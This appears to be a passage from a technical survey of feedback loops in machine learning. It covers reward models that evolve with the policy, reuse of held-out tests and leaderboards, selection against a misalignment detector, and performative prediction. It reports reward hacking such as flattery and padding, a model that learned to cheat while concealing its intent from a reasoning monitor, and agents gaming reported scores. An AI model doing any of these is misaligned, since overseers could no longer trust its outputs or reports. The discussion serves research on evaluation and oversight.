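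A second kind of evaluator advises the policy while it works. In *CAFE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching for evidence. The model can pause to ask for feedback, and the same model then acts as a critic and suggests what to do next. The reward still depends on whether the final answer is correct, so only the advice changes over time. The critic learns from pairs of similar searches on the same question, preferring the feedback given in the search that succeeded.

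The team ran five rounds on a set of questions that require several pieces of evidence. The table gives the average of two accuracy measures.

| What training updated | Final score |
|---|---|
| Neither (starting model) | 67.7 |
| Critic only | 71.3 |
| Search agent only | 83.6 |
| Both in turn | 86.6 |

Most of the gain came from training the agent, but with a frozen critic the agent's score peaked at 84.2 and then slipped. The critic's advice also changed with the agent's mistakes, mostly addressing misread results and confused names early on and more often addressing repeated searches later.

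### Cycles and evaluators that cannot keep up

An evaluator trained only on recent answers may stop penalising old exploits. Suppose a policy flatters users until new comparisons teach the reward model to penalise flattery. The policy then starts padding its answers. The next comparisons contain plenty of padding and little flattery, so a reward model trained only on them may no longer penalise flattery, and the policy can start flattering users again. Pooling all past comparisons guards against this, which may be another reason it worked best for Wolf and colleagues.

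Cycles can also arise without forgetting. In a very simple game, the evaluator picks a number x and the policy picks a number y. The evaluator wants xy to be small and the policy wants it to be large, and they balance at x = y = 0. If each takes a gradient step of size η at the same time,

$$x' = x - \eta y, \qquad y' = y + \eta x, \qquad x'^2 + y'^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

Each step takes the model and the evaluator further from the balance point. With a step size of η = 0.1, after 100 steps they have circled it about one and a half times and are 64% further away. In games of this type with bounded choices, if both players have low regret, the average of each player's choices approaches the balance point. The latest choices can keep circling, however, and developers normally deploy the latest checkpoint.

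In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the gap between proxy and reference scores narrowed from round to round, which is a good sign, but four rounds are too few to rule out a slow cycle. A more direct test is to pair evaluators from each round with policies from every other round. Liu and colleagues did this with their agents and critics. From the third round on, each agent did best with the critic from its own round, and the final critic was not always the best for earlier agents. The critics were therefore adapting to the current agent's mistakes rather than becoming more useful to every agent.

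The policy and evaluator could also settle into a stable but bad state. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang and colleagues argue that repeated adaptation can leave both with the same blind spots. If the evaluator is weaker than the policy, the policy can do well on everything the evaluator can judge and neglect the rest. The survey cites an experiment by Baker and others in which a monitor read a model's reasoning to catch cheating. When training began to penalise what the monitor caught, the model learned to cheat without revealing its intent.

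More comparisons don't help if the judges share the evaluator's mistake. If 60% of judges prefer a confident exploit to a good answer, a well-fitted reward model scores the exploit 0.41 points higher, and collecting ten times as many comparisons only makes that estimate more precise. Wolf and colleagues had an easier problem because their reference model was 17 times as large as the policy, whereas developers of the most capable models have no evaluator with such an advantage.

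### Can the final evaluator train a fresh policy?

A reward function trained alongside one policy may work only for that policy. McKinney and others showed in 2023 that reward functions learned online from human feedback can fail when used to train a new policy from scratch with a different random seed. The new policy may pass through situations that the first policy never reached or had long since stopped visiting.

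Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) ran this test in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Their method learns a correction to a reward function written by a person. In a traffic simulator, for example, the original function rewarded high average speed, so the self-driving cars learned to block a slip road to stop other cars from joining the motorway. In each round, simulated judges compare the current policy's behaviour with that of a safer reference policy. The correction mostly lowers the reward for behaviour that the original function overrated.

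The team used the repaired reward functions to train new policies with different random seeds, and these came close to the best achievable performance in simulators of traffic, pandemic restrictions and insulin dosing. When the team trained for longer than they had while repairing the reward, performance held up in traffic and improved in the pandemic simulator, but eventually deteriorated in insulin dosing. The team recommends training a new policy for only as many steps as the repair process used.

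This is encouraging, but it doesn't refute the earlier finding. The experiments used three seeds per simulator, simulated preferences and no language models. The correction also builds on a function that already assigns a reward to every situation, so it may depend less on one policy's history than a reward learned from scratch would.

Two of the language-model experiments provide similar tests, with opposite results:

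| Test | Fixed evaluator | Evaluator updated during training | Final evaluator, fresh policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAVE: AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 51.7 | 53.3 | 54.2 |
| SAVE: Arena-Hard | 30.2 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| EvoRS: writing | 56.3 | 57.0 | 56.3 |
| EvoRS: role-play | 59.9 | 65.7 | 60.6 |

SAVE's final reward model trained a fresh policy slightly better than it had trained the original one. The final EvoRS criteria lost almost all of their advantage when the team used them from the beginning, and the role-play policy finished slightly below its untrained score of 60.9. The results differ possibly because SAVE makes small changes to a general reward model, whereas EvoRS tailors its criteria to the faults of one policy at one stage. Criteria written for a policy late in training may not help one that is just starting. If so, developers who want to repeat the training would need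 to save the whole sequence of evaluators, and even that sequence might not suit a policy that develops differently.

### What has to come from outside the loop

Every method that made large gains had an outside source of information. Iterated RLHF gets information about what people want from new comparisons. CAFE had correct answers to its questions and a stronger model that wrote the first examples of useful feedback. EvoRS had a scoring model nearly seven times the size of the policy. SAVE and R2M received no new labels, but they started with reward models already trained on a great deal of preference data.

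A trusted reference policy is another useful outside source. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that the trained policy performs at least as well as the reference policy once it stops changing between rounds. The proof assumes error-free comparisons that cover everything either policy might do, which is unrealistic for a language model. The result also doesn't protect against faults in the judges.

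Developers also need outside judgement to measure progress. In the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, the same 7-billion-parameter model labelled the comparisons and scored the final policies, so the results can't show whether the policies had learned to exploit that model. Detecting this would require a second judge that scores the latest policy's answers and whose scores are kept out of the retraining data.

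## Using the same held-out test again and again

A judge can influence a model even if its scores never enter the training data. Developers use the scores to choose a checkpoint, data mixture or learning rate, or to decide whether to release the model. Each choice passes on a little information about the test's particular questions, even though no gradient flows from the test. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) gives the example of a company that checks every improvement to a system on the same internal benchmark before deploying it. The benchmark may eventually become unreliable.

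A model's score on a finite test depends partly on luck and partly on its true accuracy, meaning its accuracy on all the questions the test could have contained. Picking the model with the highest score therefore favours lucky models as well as accurate ones. If developers repeatedly build on models picked this way, the test score can keep rising while true accuracy stays the same, which is called adaptive overfitting.

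### Picking the best of 100 checkpoints

Suppose a training run has produced 100 checkpoints, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and a developer tests them all on the same 500 questions. The standard deviation of one score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500}} \approx 2.24 \text{ percentage points}$$

If the checkpoints make their errors independently, the highest of 100 scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring checkpoint therefore gets about 55.6%, although it is no better than the rest and would get about 50% on new questions.

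Real checkpoints from one run make many of the same mistakes, so their scores differ less by chance. If the correlation between their scores is ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), which reduces it to about 2.5 points at ρ = 0.8. A larger test also reduces the inflation. With 50,000 questions, it would be only 0.56 points even for independent checkpoints.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score can be sensible even if that score is too high, because when some checkpoints really are better, this method tends to find them. To get an unbiased score, the developer can test the chosen checkpoint once on questions that weren't used to choose it.

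### An attack that combines 500 scores

Someone who combines the results of many tests can inflate a score much further. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on the leaderboards of machine learning competitions, where entrants submit answers to a hidden test and see only their scores. Suppose the test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions. In a slightly stronger version of the attack, the attacker doesn't even read them:

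1. The attacker submits 500 lists of random answers. Their scores are close to 50%, with a standard deviation of half a point.
2. If a list scores below 50%, the attacker flips every answer in it, so a score of 49.6% becomes 50.4%.
3. For each question, the attacker takes the majority answer of the 500 lists and submits the result.

After step 2, the lists score 50.4% on average, so each answer is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The majority vote adds up 500 of these small advantages and scores about 57%. On new questions, the same procedure would still give random answers and score 50%. For k lists and n questions, as long as k is much smaller than n, the excess is about

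$$\frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

Blum and Hardt's original attack discards the lists that score below half instead of flipping them, which would give about 55% here.

The usual statistical guarantee doesn't cover the final list. If a developer fixes k models before seeing any scores, then with probability 1 − δ every score is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the model's true accuracy. The table compares this limit, at 95% confidence, with the attack on 10,000 questions.

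| Number of scores seen | Limit on error for models fixed in advance | Inflation from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 7.1 points |
| 5,000 | 2.5 points | 21 points |

The attacker's last submission depends on which of the 500 lists scored below half, so it could have been any of up to 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations. Replacing k with 2ᵏ in the formula changes the slow growth of √(log k / n) to order √(k/n). *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, makes the same point about data analysis in general. Each choice that depends on earlier results multiplies the number of analyses the analyst might have run.

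Reusing a test set can inflate scores most when each question has only two possible answers. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that the possible inflation is then of order √(k/n), where k is the number of models scored and n is the number of test questions. With more possible answers, the inflation falls roughly with the square root of their number, as long as k isn't too large, because a wrong guess reveals less about the right answer.

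### The reusable holdout

Hiding the test questions doesn't stop the attack, because the scores themselves leak information. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork and colleagues propose limiting what the scores reveal. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, controls access to the held-out set, or holdout:

1. A developer uses the training set freely and asks for the accuracy of a model.
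2. Thresholdout calculates the model's accuracy on both the training set and the holdout.
3. If the difference is below a threshold, which includes some random noise, Thresholdout returns the accuracy on the training set.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the accuracy on the holdout with noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

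Suppose the threshold is about four points. If a model scores 71% on the training set and 69% on the holdout, the developer sees 71% and learns only that the holdout score is close. If the holdout score is 60% instead, the developer sees a figure near 60%, and this correction uses up part of the budget.

The noise makes the algorithm differentially private, a property from research on protecting personal data. This means that replacing any one holdout example can change the probability of any answer by only a small factor. Because no single example has much effect on what the developer sees, the developer can't fit a model to the quirks of the holdout.

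The team tried this on 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. No classifier can have a true accuracy above 50% on such data. An analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on an ordinary holdout. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting. In a second experiment, 20 attributes carried real information, and the analyst could still find a good classifier using Thresholdout.

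In theory, the required holdout size grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, provided that few of them require a correction. But the constants in the proof are so large that answering 1,000 questions, with a budget of ten corrections and errors below five points with 95% confidence, would take about 70 million held-out examples. Dwork and colleagues used less noise in their experiments than the proof requires, and say that its settings are not meant for direct use.

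The paper also describes a simpler method, SparseValidate, that returns only pass or fail and stops after a set number of failures. This method helps explain why a gate that rarely rejects anything reveals so little about the held-out data. In the automated improvement loop in *Regimes*, 16 candidates reached the gate on held-out data and two failed. Sixteen pass-or-fail results can form 65,536 sequences, but only 137 contain at most two failures. If the developers had set a limit of two failures in advance, development could have taken at most 137 different paths in response to the gate's results.

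### The Ladder

Competition organisers don't need an accurate score for every submission, because a leaderboard shows only the best one so far. Blum and Hardt's Ladder uses this to reveal less:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, such as one percentage point.
2. When a submission arrives, the organiser calculates its score on the hidden test.
3. If the score beats the best published score by more than one step, the organiser rounds it to the nearest step and publishes it.
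4. Otherwise, the organiser shows the old best score again.

In the attack on 10,000 questions, the first random list would typically get a published score of 50%. A later list would have to score above 51% to raise the published score, and about one in 44 would. Raising it again would require a score above 52%, which about one list in 32,000 would get. The attacker would therefore learn almost nothing about which of the 500 lists to flip.

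With a one-point step, the published score can change only about 100 times, no matter how many submissions arrive, so there are fewer different score histories an entrant could react to. Blum and Hardt prove that with a suitable step size, the error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), and that no method can do better than (log k / n)^(1/2).

Choosing the step size in advance is awkward, so Blum and Hardt designed a version that sets it automatically. An improvement counts only if it is larger than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the question-by-question difference between the new submission and the best one so far. When two models make nearly the same mistakes, s is small, so the organiser can recognise a smaller improvement. This version withstood the attack in a simulation with 4,000 test labels. When they applied it to 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition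 on the website Kaggle, the rankings hardly changed.

An entrant with several accounts can collect more information. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### Why ordinary reuse did so little harm

Researchers reused the image-recognition tests ImageNet and CIFAR-10 for years without such protection. Others later built new versions of both, following the original procedures as closely as they could. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) summarises the results of testing models on these new versions. Accuracy fell by 11–14% on ImageNet and 3–15% on CIFAR-10, but the models kept nearly the same ranking. If years of overfitting had caused the fall, the newest models should have lost much of their lead. A better explanation is that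 the new images were somewhat different and harder.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Entrants could check their progress against the public ranking repeatedly, but the organisers scored the data for the final ranking only once.

One reason may be that most developers don't try to extract information from the test. Blum and Hardt point out that someone who reacts only to clear improvements over the previous best is effectively following their Ladder algorithm. Models trained for the same benchmark also tend to make similar predictions, so picking the one with the best score selects less for luck.

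A third explanation depends on how simple the final model is to describe. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) discusses a proposal by Arora and Zhang to count the bits needed to describe a model to someone who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test. If the description takes 50 bits, there are at most 2⁵⁰ such models, and on 10,000 questions the formula for models fixed in advance limits the inflation to about 4.4 points. The attacker's final list needs up to 500 bits just to record which lists to flip.

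Fregonara and colleagues also measured the effect of tuning directly on the test. They trained 36,000 models on five small benchmarks. For each comparison, they tried 30 settings and picked the model that scored best on the test and the one that scored best on separate validation data. On CIFAR-10, the two picks had the same test score in 48% of comparisons, almost always because they were the same model. On a paraphrase-recognition task, the scores matched in 13% of comparisons.

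Tuning on the test inflated scores by a statistically significant amount on all five benchmarks, but usually by less than the standard deviation between repeated runs. This comparison slightly understates the problem, because random variation averages out over many runs and the bias does not. Rankings barely changed when the team tuned every model on the test, but a model tuned on the test has an unfair advantage over one tuned on validation data.

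### Language-model leaderboards

Language models usually have to do many things well, which may weaken the protection that a single ranking provides. Suppose that on two tasks, one model has error rates of 10% and 90%, another has 40% and 40%, and a third has 90% and 10%. Each model is best for some users, depending on how they weight the tasks, so each can count as a new record. Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that if the number of criteria stays fixed, the test needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But once the number of criteria reaches the order of that logarithm, the test must grow with the square root of the number of submissions, as it must when every submission gets an accurate score.

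They then attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission answered every question with one of two existing models, picked at random for each question, and a majority vote combined the submissions, much as in Blum and Hardt's attack. When the benchmark gave one overall score, the attacker saw a submission's score only if it set a new record. When it gave scores by task, the attacker saw them unless an earlier submission had done better on every task. A "false win" means that the attacker came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

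| Benchmark | Score gap, one overall score | Score gap, scores by task | False wins, one overall score | False wins, scores by task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.9 points | 6.4 points | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 7.2 points | 10.5 points | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 2.0 points | 4.6 points | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM | 3.5 points | 11.9 points | 61% | 100% |

Nine in ten trials produced gaps no larger than these. The attacks used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the other benchmarks, far more than a company would normally make by hand. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem occurs in ordinary development.

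Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two anonymous models' answers, avoids a fixed test by collecting new questions every day, but companies could still choose which score to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested there before it released Llama 4. They also submitted two identical copies of their own model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between the two copies.

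Arena's *Our response* points out that the confidence intervals of the two copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is within normal noise. That is true, but a company that publishes only its best score benefits from this noise. Intervals of about ±20 points imply a standard deviation of roughly 10. If the errors were independent, the best of 27 identical copies would therefore score about 20 points too high on average.

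The two sides disagree about how large the effect is. Singh and colleagues report a simulation in which testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Arena objects that this number depends on how much variation the team assumed, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Part of the larger gain may also come from variants that really are better, which a good test should find. Arena adds that the bias fades as new votes arrive. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. This addresses the luck in the score, but readers still don't learn how many variants did badly, which the blogger Simon Willison considers a valuable signal of how well a company builds models.

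Contamination is a more direct leak, in which test questions or close copies end up in the training data. Singh and colleagues tested a milder form by fine-tuning models on varying amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit on other tasks was limited. Arena replies that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes, so the result may not apply to the live leaderboard. The models may also have learned what kind of answer the judge prefers without memorising any questions.

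AI agents that do machine learning research can consult a test far more often than people do. MLE-bench measures how many medals agents would win in 75 machine learning competitions. Its official leaderboard leaves out entries that used feedback from the test, according to *Pro² Agent* (2026). Agents can still overfit to their own validation data. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites an experiment in which choosing the final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. It attributes the gap to agents gaming the scores they report and to using the same validation set for both the search and the final choice. But some of the gap probably comes from luck, since choosing by test score favours entries that happened to do well on that test.

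### Selecting models with a misalignment detector

A test for unintended aims in a model faces the same choice between selecting and training. The post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* works through an example. Developers have a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model. Their detector passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If they train models from randomly chosen ideas until one passes, the chance that it is aligned is

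$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%$$

This takes 5.6 runs on average. If they add the detector to the training loss instead, the chance would stay at about 10%, by the post's estimate. That estimate assumes that every misaligned model that fails is very close, in its weights, to a misaligned one that passes, so a small adjustment during training could turn a failure into a pass without changing the model's aims. Selection uses only about 2.5 bits of information from the detector to find a model that passes, so the detector has much less influence.

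Developers use earlier results to decide what to try next, and the post acknowledges that they can overfit to the detector this way. It argues that in practice this has been much less of a problem than training on the test. Experience with ImageNet and Kaggle supports this, but an automated search with thousands of attempts would be closer to Blum and Hardt's attack.

The 50% figure also depends on the ideas succeeding or failing independently. A commenter on the post suggests that alignment may be either easy, with many ideas working, or hard, with almost none working. If there is an even chance that 20% of the ideas work or that none do, the average is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first try still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But developers who keep trying until a model passes will eventually get a pass even if no idea works, so the chance that their final model is aligned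 is only 35%. Each failed run should therefore lower their confidence in the remaining ideas.

The reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, writes the result of selection as a product:

$$\text{odds of alignment after a pass} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})} \times \text{odds of alignment before the test}$$

Training on the detector usually makes it a worse test, but may also raise the share of models that are aligned. In the example, suppose that training made the detector useless as a test but raised that share from 10% to 60%. The developers would then have a 60% chance of getting an aligned model, compared with 50% if they used the detector only for selection. According to the reply, this could happen if training steers a model early, before its values have settled and while it is still too weak to fool the test. Such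 a gain is less likely, though still possible, if misaligned models can easily learn to pass, as assumed in the original post.

In the reply's hypothetical example, each training run costs $10 billion, so a company might not discard four or five of them. The reply recommends using a good detector on cheaper trial runs to learn which training ideas to abandon. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* likewise suggests using detectors to study ways of preventing misalignment, and adds that more robust detectors are more useful for this.

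The original post also suggests combining several independent detectors. In the example, a model that passes two independent detectors of the same quality has a 90% chance of being aligned, and finding such a model takes about 11 runs. If the same misaligned models pass both detectors, the second detector provides no extra information.

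## When deployment changes the data used for retraining

Once people use a model, its predictions may change the data it is next trained on, whereas the questions in a held-out test stay the same however often developers use them. Suppose a trip takes 30 minutes in dry weather and would take 40 in rain if just as many people drove. If a navigation app forecasts 40 minutes on a rainy day, some drivers stay at home and the trip takes only 37.5. The developers retrain the app on that figure, the lower forecast brings some drivers back, and the next rainy trip takes 38.1 minutes. After a few more rounds the forecast settles at 38, because the trip takes 38 minutes when the app forecasts 38.

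Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, use a traffic example of this kind. Other predictions make themselves come true. If a website predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, and the visitor is more likely to watch it. Predictions that influence what they predict are called performative, and Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, gave them a general framework. Deploying a model with parameters θ produces a data distribution D(θ), and developers fit the next model to that data:

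$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Here z is an example and ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on it. Ordinary supervised learning is the special case in which D(θ) is the same for every θ.

### Stable models and optimal models

A model is performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss after its own deployment:

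$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big] \qquad\qquad \theta_{\mathrm{PO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

The first formula compares models on the same data. In the second, the data change with the model.

A coin-flip example by Perdomo and colleagues, recast here with videos, shows that the two can differ. Suppose half of a site's visitors are sports fans. When the site forecasts that each visitor has a 50% chance of clicking on a sports video, 60% of fans and 40% of the others click. Raising or lowering a group's forecast by ten percentage points moves its click rate three points in the same direction. The site must keep its forecasts for the two groups equally far from 50%, and it tries to minimize squared error.

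A forecast of 64.3% for fans is stable because 64.3% of them then click. The optimal forecast is 75%, even though only 67.5% of fans then click, because its average squared error is 0.225, compared with 0.230 for the stable forecast. The 75% forecast overstates the click rate, but it makes the two groups behave more differently, so individual clicks are easier to predict. Retraining would undo this exaggeration because 67.5% fits the new data best.

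Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, call these two ways of reducing the loss "learning" and "steering". Learning means fitting the model to the current data, while steering means changing people's behaviour so that it becomes easier to predict.

Stability is much easier to check than optimality. Developers collect data under the current model and see whether any other model fits that data better. To check optimality, they would need the data that other models would have produced. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), this is one reason to use stability as a stand-in for optimality, and another is that the main methods for reaching stability need only retraining.

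### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma} < 1$$

- ε is the sensitivity of the data: how far the distribution can move when the parameters move by one unit.
- β is the smoothness of the loss: how much its gradient can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss: how sharply it bends upwards around its lowest point.

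The ratio comes from comparing two models a distance d apart. The data they produce differ by at most εd, so the gradients of the average loss on the two datasets differ by at most βεd. At the best fit to the first dataset, the gradient on that dataset is zero, so the gradient on the second is at most βεd. Since the loss curves by at least γ, the best fit to the second dataset is at most βεd/γ away. Each retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold.

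Retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is not met. Suppose a model picks a number θ between −1 and 1 and its loss is yθ, which has no curvature. The outcome y is 0.01 times the deployed number, so the model has hardly any influence on it. If the developers deploy 1, the outcome is 0.01, and the number that minimizes the loss is −1. Deploying −1 changes the outcome to −0.01, which makes 1 the best choice, so retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever.

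Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that gradient descent has the same threshold. In their experiments, deploying the model after every example generally worked better when the model had a weak influence on the data, and collecting many examples between deployments worked better when the influence was strong.

### Retraining on all past data

Abrupt decisions violate the sensitivity condition. Suppose a school forecasts each student's risk of dropping out and gives extra help if the forecast θ is above 1/2. In an extreme case, everyone who gets help stays (outcome 0) and everyone else leaves (outcome 1). All students get the same forecast, and the developers minimise squared error. No forecast is stable, because any forecast above 1/2 leads to outcomes of 0 and any other forecast leads to outcomes of 1. This example adds a school setting to a standard counterexample from Perdomo and colleagues.

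| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast fitted to the newest data only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Forecast fitted to all past data | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

If the model is retrained on only the newest data, its forecast is completely wrong every time. If it is retrained on all past data, its forecast is the average of the earlier outcomes and settles towards 1/2.

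Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove that this is a general pattern. Run any no-regret algorithm for T rounds, deploying each model in turn and updating on the data that follow. Then form a mixture μ that picks one of the T models at random, with equal probability, each time it is used. On average over the data drawn during the run,

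$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big] \;\le\; \min_{\theta'}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta')\big] + \frac{\mathrm{Regret}_T}{T}$$

No fixed model would outperform the mixture by more than Regret(T)/T on the data the mixture produces. The theorem holds however people respond to the models, provided that losses are bounded and the algorithm's choices are deterministic given the past data.

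In the school example, fitting all past data gives a regret of about 3.1 after 1,000 rounds, so the mixture is stable to within 0.003. With only the newest data, the gap stays at 0.75.

The proof adapts online-to-batch conversion. As in the original argument, each example arrives only after the algorithm has chosen its model, so the differences between observed and expected losses form a martingale difference sequence, whose expected total is zero. Here, though, each example comes from the distribution that the current model produces, instead of from one fixed distribution. The proof works however people react to each model, because regret bounds of this kind hold even if an adversary sees the learner's choice before setting the loss.

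The guarantee applies only to a mixture of models, so a company would have to keep many old versions and choose among them at random, including early ones that may be poor. Farina and Perdomo point out that this is hard to avoid. A single stable model may not exist, and even if one does, finding it can be computationally intractable when the model's influence on the data is strong. The convexity problem with large neural networks also remains.

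The theorem also extends to data that depend on every model deployed so far, for example when years of playlists shape a listener's taste. It then guarantees that no fixed model would have had a much lower average loss on the data that arrived than the sequence of deployed models had.

A stable model can still perform poorly. Suppose the click rate on a site always matches the site's forecast. Every forecast is then stable, but a forecast of 50% has an average squared error of 0.25, the highest possible here, while forecasts of 0% and 100% have no error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data never contradict them. Ordinary regret also misses this problem, because it compares forecasts on the data the deployed model produced and ignores how a different forecast would have changed that data.

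A model can minimize its loss function and still lead to bad outcomes if the loss function doesn't account for them. In the school example, the optimal forecast is exactly 1/2, which has a squared error of 0.25, but every student drops out. A forecast of 0.51 would have a slightly higher error, 0.26, and no students would drop out.

### Stable signals

Retraining can also converge to something useful when a model has a strong influence on its data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that outcomes have a part that doesn't depend on the model. For example, a video's watch time might depend partly on its quality, f\*, and partly on the site's prediction f, because the site promotes videos with high predictions. If developers repeatedly minimise squared error plus a penalty δ on large predictions, then

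$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + \beta f_t}{1+\delta}$$

Here α is the strength of the stable signal, and β is now the strength of the feedback from prediction to outcome. With α = 1, f\* = 1, β = 1.5 and a starting prediction of 0, the penalty decides whether retraining converges:

| Number of retrainings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty (δ = 0) | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.75 | 8.13 | Grows without limit |
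| Penalty of δ = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.16 | 1.37 | 2 |

In general, retraining converges when |β| is less than 1 + δ, and the limit is αf\*/(1 + δ − β). This limit preserves only the direction of the signal, which for a set of videos means their relative quality. It is not an accurate forecast, since when the site predicts 2, the actual watch time is 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4. It also differs from the stable point of the problem without the penalty, which is −2 and makes no sense as a watch time.

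The penalty may be enough for a site that only needs a ranking. Suppose one video has a quality of 1 and a starting prediction of 10, and a better one has a quality of 3 and a starting prediction of 0. With a penalty of δ = 1, the better video overtakes the worse one on the fifth retraining, and the predictions approach 2 for the worse video and 6 for the better one. Without the penalty, both predictions grow without limit and the worse video always stays ahead.

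Developers can also estimate the feedback from three successive models. In the table's second row, the prediction rises by 0.5 and then by 0.375. Multiplying the ratio of these steps, 0.75, by 1 + δ gives β = 1.5. Noisy data would make the estimate less exact.

The result depends on a stable signal that is present in every round and unaffected by the model. If α is zero, the data contain no signal to recover. If creators start making whatever the recommender promotes, or recommendations change what viewers enjoy, f\* itself changes. Feedback must also be about equally strong for every item to preserve the ranking. Suppose the video of quality 3 gets no feedback and the video of quality 1 has β = 1.5. With δ = 1, their predictions approach 1.5 and 2, so the worse video ranks first.

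Hardt also assumes that every kind of item keeps appearing in the data. A recommender can easily violate this assumption because it determines which items people see.

### Recommendation systems

If a recommender underestimates someone's interest in a topic, it rarely shows them that topic, so it collects little evidence that it is wrong. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied what happened when a large Chinese short-video platform accidentally interrupted this pattern. For a week in 2022, the platform promoted videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. For a randomly selected 10% of users, it raised these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed.

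Late-night use rose by 14.75% in that group compared with other users, and total use by 2.18%. In the eighth week after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. Over those eight weeks, the share of gaming videos in the group's feeds was 3.9% higher than in other users' feeds, and the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower. Luo and colleagues conclude that the reminders revealed an unmet interest in celebrity entertainment, and that the recommender learned from the new data and kept serving related videos.

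Because the platform assigned users at random, the campaign very probably caused the rise. The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. The lasting changes in the feeds support the explanation, but users also played a larger share of the recommended videos in almost every category, which could mean that the recommendations improved or that the users themselves changed. The effect is also surprisingly large. Only 18.5% of the treated group saw a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others, which implies that seeing one raised late-night use by 93% that week.

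A recommender can affect individuals differently from the group as a whole. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), simulated shops repeatedly retrained recommenders on purchases. Individual customers bought a wider range of products, but total demand generally became concentrated on fewer products.

### Training on model-generated text

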